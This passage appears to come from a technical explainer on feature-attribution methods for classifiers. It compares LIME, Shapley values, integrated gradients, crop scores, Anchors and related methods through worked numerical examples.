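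Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues used the lasso as a shortcut. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. They then fitted the weights of the K chosen features by least squares. The default image software instead uses ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so shrinks them without dropping any. It gives every superpixel a weight and selects superpixels only at the display stage. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the ridge penalty hardly matters with 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels, so they leave it out of their analysis, and the calculations here leave it out too.

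### What the list suggests about "bad"

The fit is easiest to follow if every copy counts equally, which means setting all the closeness factors to 1. The weight of a word is then the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

- "not": (0.9 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35
- "bad": (0.9 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.05

The constant is 0.275, so the linear model predicts 0.675 for the full review, 0.625 for "not", 0.325 for "bad" and 0.275 for the empty text. Each prediction is wrong by 0.225. R², the usual measure of fit, is about 0.38, which means the linear model reproduces about 38% of the variation in the scores.

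Deleting "bad" drops the score from 0.9 to 0.4 and turns a positive verdict into a negative one. But a display of only the top word would show "not" in green, and its reader would probably conclude that "bad" played no part in the decision. A reader who saw both words would conclude that "bad" played almost no part.

This isn't a perverse way to read the list. *LIME* (2016), a blog post that introduced the method, tells readers to do the same subtraction. An email had a score of 0.57 for "atheism", and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both, according to the post, brings the score close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. For "not bad" the same arithmetic predicts 0.85 after deleting "bad" and 0.55 after deleting "not", when the true scores are 0.4 and 0.1. (It gets the deletion of both words right, at 0.5.)

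A reader might also assume that the weight applies to other reviews and take "not" for a word of praise, because the display doesn't show how far a weight applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give a real example in *Anchors*. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes words in sequence, to recognise sentiment. It classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive weight. But in another sentence they explained, "not" had no such positive influence.

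The R² of 0.38 would have been a useful warning here. The software calculates it, and the 2016 paper suggested showing users such an estimate. But in 2018, the same three researchers wrote that LIME's explanations don't indicate how faithful they are.

### How the bandwidth changes the weights

With the default bandwidth, the four versions of the review no longer count equally. The closeness factors are 1 for the full text, 0.50 for each one-word version and 0.0003 for the empty text, which therefore has almost no effect on the result. The weights become 0.80 for "not" and 0.50 for "bad", the same as those found by removing one word at a time.

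The R² also rises above 0.99, because a linear model with a constant and two weights can always match three scores. But the model predicts −0.40 for the empty text, and a probability can't be negative. A high R² therefore shows only that the model fits the copies that count most in the fit, which depend on the bandwidth.

The bandwidth can change a weight's sign. Suppose the empty text had scored 0.7 instead of 0.5. The equal-count fit would then give "bad" −0.05, while the default bandwidth would still give it +0.50. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found a real example where "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and found the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

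For images, the default has nearly the opposite effect. If an image has 100 superpixels and a coin toss decides whether each is removed, about 96% of the copies are missing between 40 and 60 of them. The closeness factors of these copies lie between 0.67 and 0.34, so they all count to a similar degree. Copies with only a few superpixels missing would have a high factor, but they almost never occur. LIME is meant to give local explanations, but its weights for an image describe how the classifier behaves when about half of the picture is missing.

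### Shapley values and SHAP

A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the features can be added. "Not bad" has two words, so there are two orders. Adding "not" first lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, an effect of −0.1. Adding it second raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect of +0.8. The average is 0.35. For "bad", the effects are −0.4 and +0.5, which average 0.05. These are the same weights as in the equal-count fit.

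With more features, it is easier to group the orders by which features are already present. For a set F of M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

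The methods differ in how they assign the effect of combining the two words. Alone, "not" scores −0.1 and "bad" scores −0.4, which adds up to −0.5. Together they score +0.4, so the combination adds 0.9. The Shapley value gives half of this 0.9 to each word (−0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35 and −0.4 + 0.45 = 0.05). Removing one word at a time gives all of it to each word (−0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 and −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5). In both cases, a single number per word doesn't show that part of the score comes from the combination.

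*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, gives an argument for the Shapley split. Among explanations that assign one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the weights add up to the classifier's actual score. Here 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.9, whereas the equal-count fit, with its different constant, reaches only 0.675.
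- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a weight of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, the feature's weight must not fall.

SHAP applies Shapley values to a classifier, with a particular rule for missing features. In principle, f(S) is the classifier's average score over the values that the missing features might take, given the features that are present. That average is hard to calculate, so the software usually uses simpler replacement values.

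The paper also compared the Shapley split with the way people divide a score. Thirty people were given a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They divided the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. Shapley values give each symptom +1, and the most common answer matched SHAP much better than it matched LIME. This is evidence that the split is plausible. But the weights "fever +1, cough +1" don't show that curing the cough would raise the score to 5.

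Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose method, calculates Shapley values with LIME's own machinery. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes it as a linear fit with squared errors, like LIME's, in which only the importance of the copies is different. For a copy that keeps k of the M features, Kernel SHAP replaces the closeness factor with

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, the factor is 0.25 for copies that keep one or three features and 0.125 for copies that keep two. It is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, which forces the linear model to match those two scores exactly. LIME treats a nearly empty copy as almost worthless, while Kernel SHAP gives it as much influence as a nearly complete one.

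### Why the methods disagree when there are more features

Shapley values and the equal-count fit agree on "not bad" because there are only two features. Each word has two possible contexts, with or without the other word, and both methods count the two contexts equally. With three or more features, the Shapley formula gives extra influence to the nearly empty and nearly full contexts. The equal-count fit still treats all contexts alike:

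φ_i = (1 / 2^(M−1)) · Σ ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

Game theorists call this number the Banzhaf value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an unweighted linear fit to all the copies produces it, a result that goes back to Hammer and Holzman in 1992. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) notes that it differs from the Shapley value only in how much weight it gives each context. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists both in a table with the method of removing one feature at a time. All three methods add and subtract the same classifier scores, but multiply them by different numbers.

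The choice can change which word gets the largest weight. Suppose a review reads "not half bad, fun". The classifier gives an empty text a score of 0.20. The word "fun" always adds 0.18, while "not half bad" adds 0.60 only if all three words are present.

| Method | "not", "half" and "bad" (each) | "fun" |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Equal-count fit (Banzhaf value) | 0.15 | 0.18 |

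"Fun" ranks last with Shapley values but first with the equal-count fit, where a reader shown only the top word learns nothing about the phrase that contributed most to the decision. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* reports that the choice between the Shapley factors and LIME's closeness factors significantly affects how a method divides such combined effects. All the methods are certain to agree only when the classifier's features contribute independently.

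### Gradients

Removing features takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the classifier. A tool with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient instead, which takes little more than one run. But the gradient can be close to zero where the network is most confident, the weakness Baehrens and colleagues found.

The integrated gradients method addresses this by gradually fading the image into a replacement, such as a black image, and averaging the gradients calculated at several points along the way. A pixel's weight is its average gradient multiplied by the difference between its original and replacement values.

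"Not bad" shows how these methods relate to the others. Suppose each word could be partly present, with a for the amount of "not" and b for the amount of "bad", both between 0 and 1. The simplest smooth formula that fits all four scores is

score = 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.9ab

At the full text, where a = b = 1, the gradient is 0.8 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", as when removing one word at a time. Averaged along the straight path from the empty text to the full one, it is 0.35 and 0.05, the same as the Shapley values. (A classifier with other behaviour between the four versions could give different gradients.)

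Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients on real networks. For each image, they added up the integrated gradients of the pixels in each superpixel, then compared the five superpixels with the highest totals to LIME's top five. They measured overlap by dividing the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
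|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks in the last two rows are much larger and more accurate than the others. For those two, an overlap of 0.35 to 0.43 means that the lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. That is far more than chance, but not enough to substitute one method for the other. The gradient method took 20 gradient calculations, compared with LIME's 1,000 runs. The link also doesn't hold for classifiers that aren't smooth. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but LIME can still explain it.

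### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same image give slightly different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of copies grows, the weights approach a fixed limit that depends only on the classifier, the image and LIME's settings.

The theorem is of little help in choosing how many copies to use in practice. The number it requires grows with d⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels. For 100 superpixels and the default bandwidth, that product alone is about 6 × 10⁴¹, compared with the software's 1,000 copies. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) gives a much better guarantee for the equal-count fit. It proves an error bound for a regression method that needs a number of runs proportional only to n log n,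 where n is the number of features.

The more useful part of the theory is a formula for the limit itself. It is complicated in general but becomes simple when the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally:

β_j = 2 · ( E[f(x) | z_j = 1] − E[f(x)] )

Here β_j is the weight of superpixel j, E[f(x)] is the average score over all copies, and E[f(x) | z_j = 1] is the average over the copies in which superpixel j is visible. The weight is twice the difference. For "not", the average is 0.65 over the copies that contain the word and 0.475 over all copies, which gives 0.35 again.

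The weights are therefore linear in the classifier. If a company averages the scores of two networks, LIME's weights for the combination are the averages of its weights for the two networks, apart from random variation. This holds at any bandwidth.

For a classifier that is itself linear in the pixels, the limit is exact and the bandwidth drops out:

β_j = Σ λ_u · (x_u − r_u)

The sum runs over the pixels u in the superpixel, where λ_u is the classifier's coefficient for the pixel, x_u is the pixel's value, and r_u is its replacement value. This weight is what one would hope for, but it depends heavily on the replacement value. For example, a linear classifier might recognise daytime scenes by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. Filling a superpixel with its own mean colour, as the software does by default, leaves the total brightness unchanged. Every superpixel therefore gets a weight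 of zero, even though the classifier uses only brightness.

### Evidence spread over several parts

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the limit for a simple shape detector. This classifier gives a score of 1 if all the pixels in a certain shape are brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They assumed that LIME blacks out the missing patches.

If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0. If it is spread over p superpixels, each of them gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1) at a large bandwidth. This weight is the difference between the average score when the superpixel is visible and the average when it is hidden. When it is visible, the score is 1 only if the other p − 1 are visible too, and since each is visible with probability 1/2, the average is 1/2^(p−1). When it is hidden, the score is always 0. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this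 on a handwritten digit, using 1,000 copies and the default penalty, and the measured weights agreed with the theory.

They describe the result as an even division of the importance among the patches, but the total also shrinks as the number of patches grows. Two patches get 0.5 each, for a total of 1. Five get 0.06 each, for a total of 0.31, and ten get 0.002 each, for a total of 0.02. Yet hiding any one of the ten patches takes the score from 1 to 0. If an unrelated patch of wallpaper raised the score by 0.01 whatever else was visible, it would rank above all ten.

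With so many patches, 1,000 copies are also too few to measure the weights. On average, only one random copy in 1,024 leaves all ten patches visible. In more than a third of runs, the original image would be the only one with a score of 1. LIME could not then distinguish the ten patches that matter from the rest, because every patch is visible in the original.

Real networks are seldom as strict as the shape detector, and usually still recognise a guitar with one corner missing, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever a classifier needs several parts at once. The weights also depend on where the superpixel borders fall. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, a weight is roughly halved even if only a very small portion of the shape crosses into a neighbouring patch. A finer division of the image can therefore make the decisive object look less important although the classifier is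 unchanged.

Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis of text gives a milder result, because the text software picks the number of words to delete at random, with every number equally likely, rather than tossing a coin for each word. Some copies therefore lack only a few words, and a phrase is more likely to survive whole. For a classifier that gives a score of 1 only if p particular words are all present, their formulas imply a weight of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) for each of those words, if the text is long and the bandwidth large.

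| Parts needed | One at a time | Shapley value | LIME, text | LIME, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

So a low weight can mean that a part matters little, or that it matters only in combination with many others. Removing one part at a time would reveal the second case, but that method fails when any one of several cues is enough, and LIME does better there. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a classifier that gives a restaurant review a score of 1 if it contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them doesn't change the score, so each would get a weight of zero. By their formulas, LIME gives "food" a weight of about 0.7 and each of the other two about 0.2. In 100 runs on a Yelp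 review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave the three words high weights and the rest weights near zero, as the theory predicted.

Some linear text classifiers use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in other documents. For these classifiers, LIME's weight for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 arises because the classifier rescales each document to a standard length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. This factor is roughly the same for every word as long as no single word dominates the document, so LIME ranks the words correctly even though its weights are too large.

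## Choosing the parts to show and cropping the image

LIME may calculate weights for a hundred patches of a photograph, but users normally see about ten. The software sorts the patches by weight, keeps the top K and greys out the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues kept only patches with positive weights, because these suggest why the classifier might predict that a class is present. Lindl and colleagues instead show the ten patches with the largest weights regardless of sign, and shade a patch darker green the more strongly it supports the class.

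Software libraries leave these choices to the developer. ELI5, a Python library for explaining classifiers, has a setting called "top". A single number selects the largest weights regardless of sign, while a pair sets separate limits for positive and negative features. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* has one option to show only positive patches and another to hide the rest of the image. Someone who sees only the finished picture may not know which settings produced it.

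### How K changes the message

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.80 for "fishing boat", and LIME divides the photograph into 17 patches. The invented weights below, plus a constant of 0.01, add up to the score.

| Patches | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Row of passenger windows | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Mast | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Water (6 patches) | +0.09 | +0.54 |
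| Sky (8 patches) | +0.01 | +0.08 |

Ranking patches individually makes a cue look minor when it is spread over many of them. If the tool shows only positive weights and K is 2, users see the hull and the mast and will probably conclude that the classifier recognises boats. If K is 8, they also see all six patches of water and may suspect that it mainly recognises water. That is closer to the truth, because the water contributes 0.54 in total and the hull and mast together only 0.32.

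If K is 12, the image also shows four patches of sky. They are as visible as the hull, although each has a twentieth of the hull's weight. If the tool ignores the sign of the weights, setting K to 2 shows the hull and the passenger windows, but the windows count against "fishing boat", perhaps because they suggest a ferry.

In the 2016 version of LIME, K can also affect the weights, because LIME refits its linear model using only the K features it chose.

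### What the greyed-out picture omits

A picture that shows only the positive patches leaves out the evidence against the classifier's decision. If the boat is a ferry, the windows that the tool greyed out were the best clue that the classifier had made a mistake.

The picture also omits the relative size of the weights, since each patch is either visible or hidden. Shading the patches by weight would show it. According to the documentation of VisuaLIME, a rewrite of LIME for images, the original software instead bases a patch's opacity on the highest colour value within it. A white sail could therefore look more important than a dark hull with the same weight.

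Users also can't see how well the linear model fitted the classifier's scores. A picture based on a fit as poor as the one for "not bad" looks the same as one based on a good fit. The picture also doesn't show combined effects, so two visible patches look the same whether the classifier needs both of them or either one is enough.

### The guitar and the fretboard

Ribeiro and colleagues use a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, which the network mistakenly classifies as "electric guitar". They attribute the mistake to the fretboard, which is visible in the greyed-out picture for that class. They say this explanation increases trust even though the top class is wrong, because it shows that the network isn't behaving unreasonably.

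But acoustic guitars have fretboards too. A high weight for "electric guitar" means that the fretboard raises that score. The fretboard explains the mistake only if it raises the score for "electric guitar" more than the score for "acoustic guitar".

Because LIME's weights are linear in the classifier's scores, subtracting a patch's weight for "acoustic guitar" from its weight for "electric guitar" gives the patch's contribution to the gap between the two scores, which is 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08 here. This requires both fits to use the same copies of the image and all the patches. Suppose the fretboard has weights of 0.12 for "electric guitar" and 0.11 for "acoustic guitar", while a patch at the edge of the guitar's body has 0.03 and −0.03. The fretboard would dominate the "electric guitar" picture because of its larger weight, but it contributes only 0.01 to the gap, while the edge of the body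 contributes 0.06. The fretboard therefore explains very little of the mistake.

Even if the fretboard does make the network favour "electric guitar", the picture doesn't show which of its properties matters. The network might be responding to the dark wood, the parallel lines of the strings and frets, the long narrow shape, or some part of the dog that falls within the same patches. It might also favour "electric guitar" because it detects no sound hole, and no patch can show a missing feature. One could distinguish some of these possibilities by recolouring the fretboard or blurring the strings and running the network again, but the paper's only evidence is the picture.

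*Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an O'Reilly article by the same researchers, also goes beyond its evidence. Inception correctly labelled a photograph "tree frog" but also gave "pool table" some probability. The article explains this by saying that the frog's hands and eyes look like billiard balls, especially on a green background. This may be right, but the resemblance is an interpretation by people looking at the picture. The green alone might have made "pool table" more probable, since pool tables are usually green.

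### The husky and the flute

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that maps of important regions show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. The example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two attention maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps are nearly identical, so they can't explain why the network assigned the image to one class rather than the other.

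Rudin also criticises the habit of showing only the map for the correct class. A sensible-looking map around the dog reassures readers, who don't see that the map for "flute" looks the same. The maps could be identical for every class even if the classifier were always wrong.

This second criticism doesn't apply to the guitar example, where Ribeiro and colleagues showed separate pictures for three classes. The husky example also comes from one photograph and a different kind of map, so it doesn't prove that LIME's pictures are equally uninformative. But even when pictures differ between classes, they show only locations. Choosing a fixed number of patches can also make an unlikely class look well supported. If the network gives "transverse flute" a score of 0.0001, LIME can still display the ten patches that raise it most, and the picture doesn't show how small their weights are.

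### Rectangular crops and the crop score

Greying out the unselected patches keeps the selected ones in their original positions. The alternative is to crop the image to a rectangle around the selected patches, enlarge it and run the classifier on the result. Cropping requires no replacement value for hidden pixels and leaves no patch-shaped holes.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, proposed rectangular crops because masks can introduce new evidence. Filling a region with green, for instance, might suggest grass and raise the score for "giraffe". In another example, a specially constructed mask stopped the classifier from recognising a tabby cat, though people would hardly notice the change to the photograph.

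Their crop score uses the smallest rectangle that contains the whole selected region. They stretch this rectangle to the classifier's input size, ignoring its proportions, and calculate

score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the image area, p is the probability that the classifier gives to the class when it sees only the rectangle, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. The limit of 0.05 stops tiny rectangles from getting extreme scores. Some invented cases:

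| Rectangle | Area | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Tight crop | 20% | 0.80 | −1.39 |
| Tighter crop | 10% | 0.40 | −1.39 |
| Tightest crop | 5% | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Whole dog | 50% | 0.95 | −0.64 |
| Dog's face | 10% | 0.70 | −1.95 |

Halving a crop's area exactly offsets halving its probability. A crop that the classifier gives a low probability can therefore score as well as one with a high probability, if it is small enough.

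The last two rows illustrate an objection in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020). The crop score penalises a map that covers a whole dog, because the face is enough for the classifier. The paper proposes measuring the share of the map's total importance that falls inside a box drawn around the labelled object. But this measures agreement with the person who drew the box. If a classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them, an accurate map would score poorly.

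The crop score does at least involve running the classifier, but a good score doesn't require a good explanation. Dabkowski and Gal calculated average scores for the GoogLeNet network on ImageNet photographs:

| Rectangle | Average crop score |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.37 |
| Centre of the image, half its area | 0.65 |
| Around the region found with gradients | 0.45 |
| Around the region found by their own method | 0.32 |
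| Drawn by people around the object | 0.28 |

The central rectangle is the same for every photograph and uses no information about the classifier. It still achieves more than two thirds of their method's improvement over the whole image, because many ImageNet photographs have a large object in the middle.

Researchers still use the score, as Lindl and colleagues did to compare LIME with their inpainting version. For each explanation, they try 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the largest weight. They draw a rectangle around the patches above each threshold, score it, and keep the best of the 20 scores. This avoids an arbitrary choice of K, but it can inflate every explanation's score.

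A rectangular crop covers nearly the whole image if the two highest-weighted patches are in opposite corners. Stretching the crop to a square also distorts its contents. If a crop 100 pixels wide and 50 high is stretched to 224 by 224, a round clock face becomes a tall oval. With any kind of crop, the top K patches may be too few to keep the classifier's decision or more than it needs, because the tool doesn't search for the smallest part of the image that keeps it.

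### Crops that people recognise

People may judge a crop by whether they can recognise the object in it. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, September 2026) measured this directly. Its method divides an image into shapes and estimates a Shapley value for each one. A shape is a connected region that is darker or brighter than some threshold, with any holes filled in. Small shapes can lie inside larger ones.

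In the study, 43 people looked at photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they saw a heatmap and a masked image, then chose the object's class from four options or answered "Not sure". The masked image for MorphoSHAP showed only the shape with the highest weight. For the three other methods, it showed the most important pixels, up to the same total area, so no method benefited from revealing more of the photograph.

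| Method | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network to draw a coarse heatmap. The last two methods estimate Shapley values for regions of the image. The two-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance, because each method received only a couple of hundred answers. When participants then saw the original photograph, its label and all four heatmaps, they preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of their choices.

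The paper calls the naming task forward simulation, but in forward simulation people predict the classifier's output, and here they had to name what was in the photograph. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph without running the classifier would probably do very well. The study also didn't compare the methods with random regions of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy came from people's ability to recognise a dog from almost any large piece of it.

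Conversely, an accurate explanation can show a crop that people can't recognise. If a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves, the accurate crop shows snow, and nobody could name the animal from it. Dabkowski and Gal show a small region of a seal photograph, with whiskers and part of a face, that they say even a person would find hard to recognise. The classifier was more than 90% confident that this region showed a seal.

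The other tests in *MorphoSHAP* also suggest that recognisability and faithfulness are different things. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated insertion scores for ImageNet photographs, restoring the most important parts first (higher is better). Grad-CAM, whose crops people recognised most often, scored 0.685, compared with 0.876 for MorphoSHAP. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the test restored whole shapes for MorphoSHAP.)

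### Showing what as well as where

MorphoSHAP is meant to describe the evidence in words. It classifies each shape by size and geometry and produces sentences such as "The prediction is mainly supported by a large complex structure". On 493 traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, it found and correctly named the shape 74% of the time. But even when the name is correct, the classifier may have relied on something else in the region, such as the red color of a "large circular structure". Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a classifier relies on fine textures.

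Another approach is to put crops from other images beside the highlighted region. Rudin describes a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that uses such crops to classify images. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a typical blue jay. To classify a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the photograph are to the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient and adds up the results for each class. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the display pairs the bird's head with the head of another clay-coloured sparrow, and does the same for its throat and feathers.

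The network adds up these similarities, so the display is faithful in the same way as the table for the linear hotel classifier. Rudin reports that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones but about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. However, a company can't use a prototype network to explain a classifier it already has; it would have to replace that classifier. Users can also see that the network scores two heads as similar, but not whether this is because of the colour, the markings or the shape of the beak.

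Concept methods look for recurring patterns inside an existing network. Thomas Fel and colleagues published one such method, CRAFT, in 2023. It cuts many crops from images of one class, records the network's internal response to each, and breaks these responses into a few patterns, called concepts. CRAFT illustrates each concept with the crops that contain it most strongly, estimates how much it matters for the class, and marks where it occurs in the image to be explained.

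For the guitar photograph, such a method might show the fretboard next to a dozen other crops that produce the same internal pattern. If these include fretboards of many colours, dark wood is an unlikely explanation. If they include ladders and railway tracks, the network is probably responding to parallel lines. But users still have to work out what the crops have in common, and if every crop shows a dark, narrow fretboard with strings, they can't tell which of these properties the network uses.

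## Finding the smallest part of the input that keeps the decision

Some methods search for a set of features that is enough by itself to produce the decision, rather than showing a fixed number of features. They check the set by running the classifier on it.

A subset of features is sufficient if the classifier's decision stays the same when all the other features are given replacement values. A sufficient subset is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also sufficient. A subset is necessary if removing it from the full input changes the decision.

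The hotel guest's complaint about the refund desk has examples of each. Suppose the linear classifier answers "complaint" whenever the probability is above 0.5.

| Words that remain | Total | Probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| refund | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| rude | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| refused | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| refused, but | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| refund, lovely | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| All except refund and rude | −1.2 | 0.23 |

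"Refund" and "rude" are each sufficient alone. The pair "refused" and "but" is also sufficient, and it is minimal because neither word is enough alone, but it isn't the smallest sufficient subset. "Refund" and "rude" together are a necessary subset, which Martens and Provost's method would show.

A sufficient subset is guaranteed to produce the decision only when the rest of the message is missing. For example, adding "lovely" to "refund" changes the decision.

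### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start from the full input and work downwards:

1. Hide each remaining feature in turn, run the classifier, and permanently hide the feature whose loss leaves the highest score.
2. Repeat until nothing is left, and note the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the one hidden last, until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
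4. Hide that subset and search the rest in the same way. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach the threshold.

In the hotel message, "lovely" is hidden first, because hiding it raises the total to 3.5, and "refund" is hidden last. Restoring "refund" gives a probability of 0.67, so "refund" alone is the first subset. The next round finds "rude". With both hidden, the probability is 0.23 and the search stops. It never reports "refused" and "but", because "lovely" is still visible and lowers the score. Hiding all the subsets the method finds is guaranteed to change the decision, but the method may miss some sufficient subsets.

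Because the search starts with the full input and removes features, it tests each feature alongside those that remain and keeps features that matter only in combination. For (1 OR 1), it returns two subsets of one value each, whereas for a classifier that needs both values, it returns one subset containing both. A list of weights can't show this difference.

The 12 distinct words of the hotel message require 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 runs of the classifier, while the 1,024 pixels of a 32 by 32 photograph require about 525,000.

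Carter and colleagues compared their subsets with LIME's top words on beer reviews, using a network that predicts how highly the reviewer rated the aroma. When they kept the same number of words but chose those with the largest LIME weights, the score often fell far below the threshold of 0.85. LIME's list had to be much longer to be sufficient. The comparison favours backward selection, which picks words to pass this test, but it still means that LIME's top words often would not have produced the decision on their own. The sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma often failed the test too.

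### Anchors

An anchor is a rule of the form "if these words are present, the classifier will almost always predict this class". Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule by its precision and coverage, both calculated from perturbed copies of the input. Precision is the share of copies containing the anchor that get the original class. Coverage is the share of all copies that contain the anchor. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. In the original paper, τ is 0.95.

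The search starts with an empty rule, which fits every copy, and tries adding each word. For "This movie is not bad", suppose "not" has a precision of 0.60, "bad" 0.35 and every other word about 0.50. The search keeps "not" and tries adding each of the other words. If "not" and "bad" together reach 0.98, it stops. A fuller version keeps several candidate rules at each step and returns the one with the widest coverage.

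Every estimate of precision requires running the classifier, so the method concentrates on two candidates at a time. It repeatedly draws new copies for the one with the best average so far and for the one that could still turn out to be better, given the uncertainty. It moves on once the lower limit for the first is above the upper limit for the second, within a small tolerance.

Backward selection tests a subset against one neutral background. Anchors replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, so a rule has to hold in many sentences. The rule is therefore a better guide to how the classifier will treat new text, provided the random sentences resemble real ones.

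*A Sea of Words* (2022) shows a four-word anchor for a positive restaurant review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The coverage is easy to misread because the 12% refers to altered copies of this one review. The share of real reviews that contain all four words may be far smaller. The paper also proves that an anchor can leave out an important word if it occurs too often in the text. If the method replaces each occurrence half the time, a word that occurs five times will still appear at least once in 97% of the copies, so an anchor can reach a precision of 0.95 without including that word.

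Some anchors expose odd behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about pictures. When they asked what animal a picture featured, the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" when they asked what floor the picture featured. For images, they kept some superpixels and covered the rest with another photograph. The Inception network predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for pictures in which pieces of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body.

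### ReX

ReX, a program for image classifiers, draws on a formal theory of causation. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the image at random into four parts.
2. Run the classifier on the combinations of visible and covered parts, and note which ones keep the class.
3. Give each part a responsibility, a number for how much it influences the class.
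4. Divide the parts in the successful combinations into smaller ones and test those in the same way.
5. Start again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a map of each pixel's responsibility.
6. Add pixels to a blank image, most responsible first, until the classifier's top class is the original one.

In the theory behind ReX, a part's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must change before changing this one makes a difference. In (1 OR 1), hiding either value matters only once the other is hidden, so each gets 1/2 instead of zero. Finding a minimal set of pixels would take too long, so ReX's sets are only approximately minimal.

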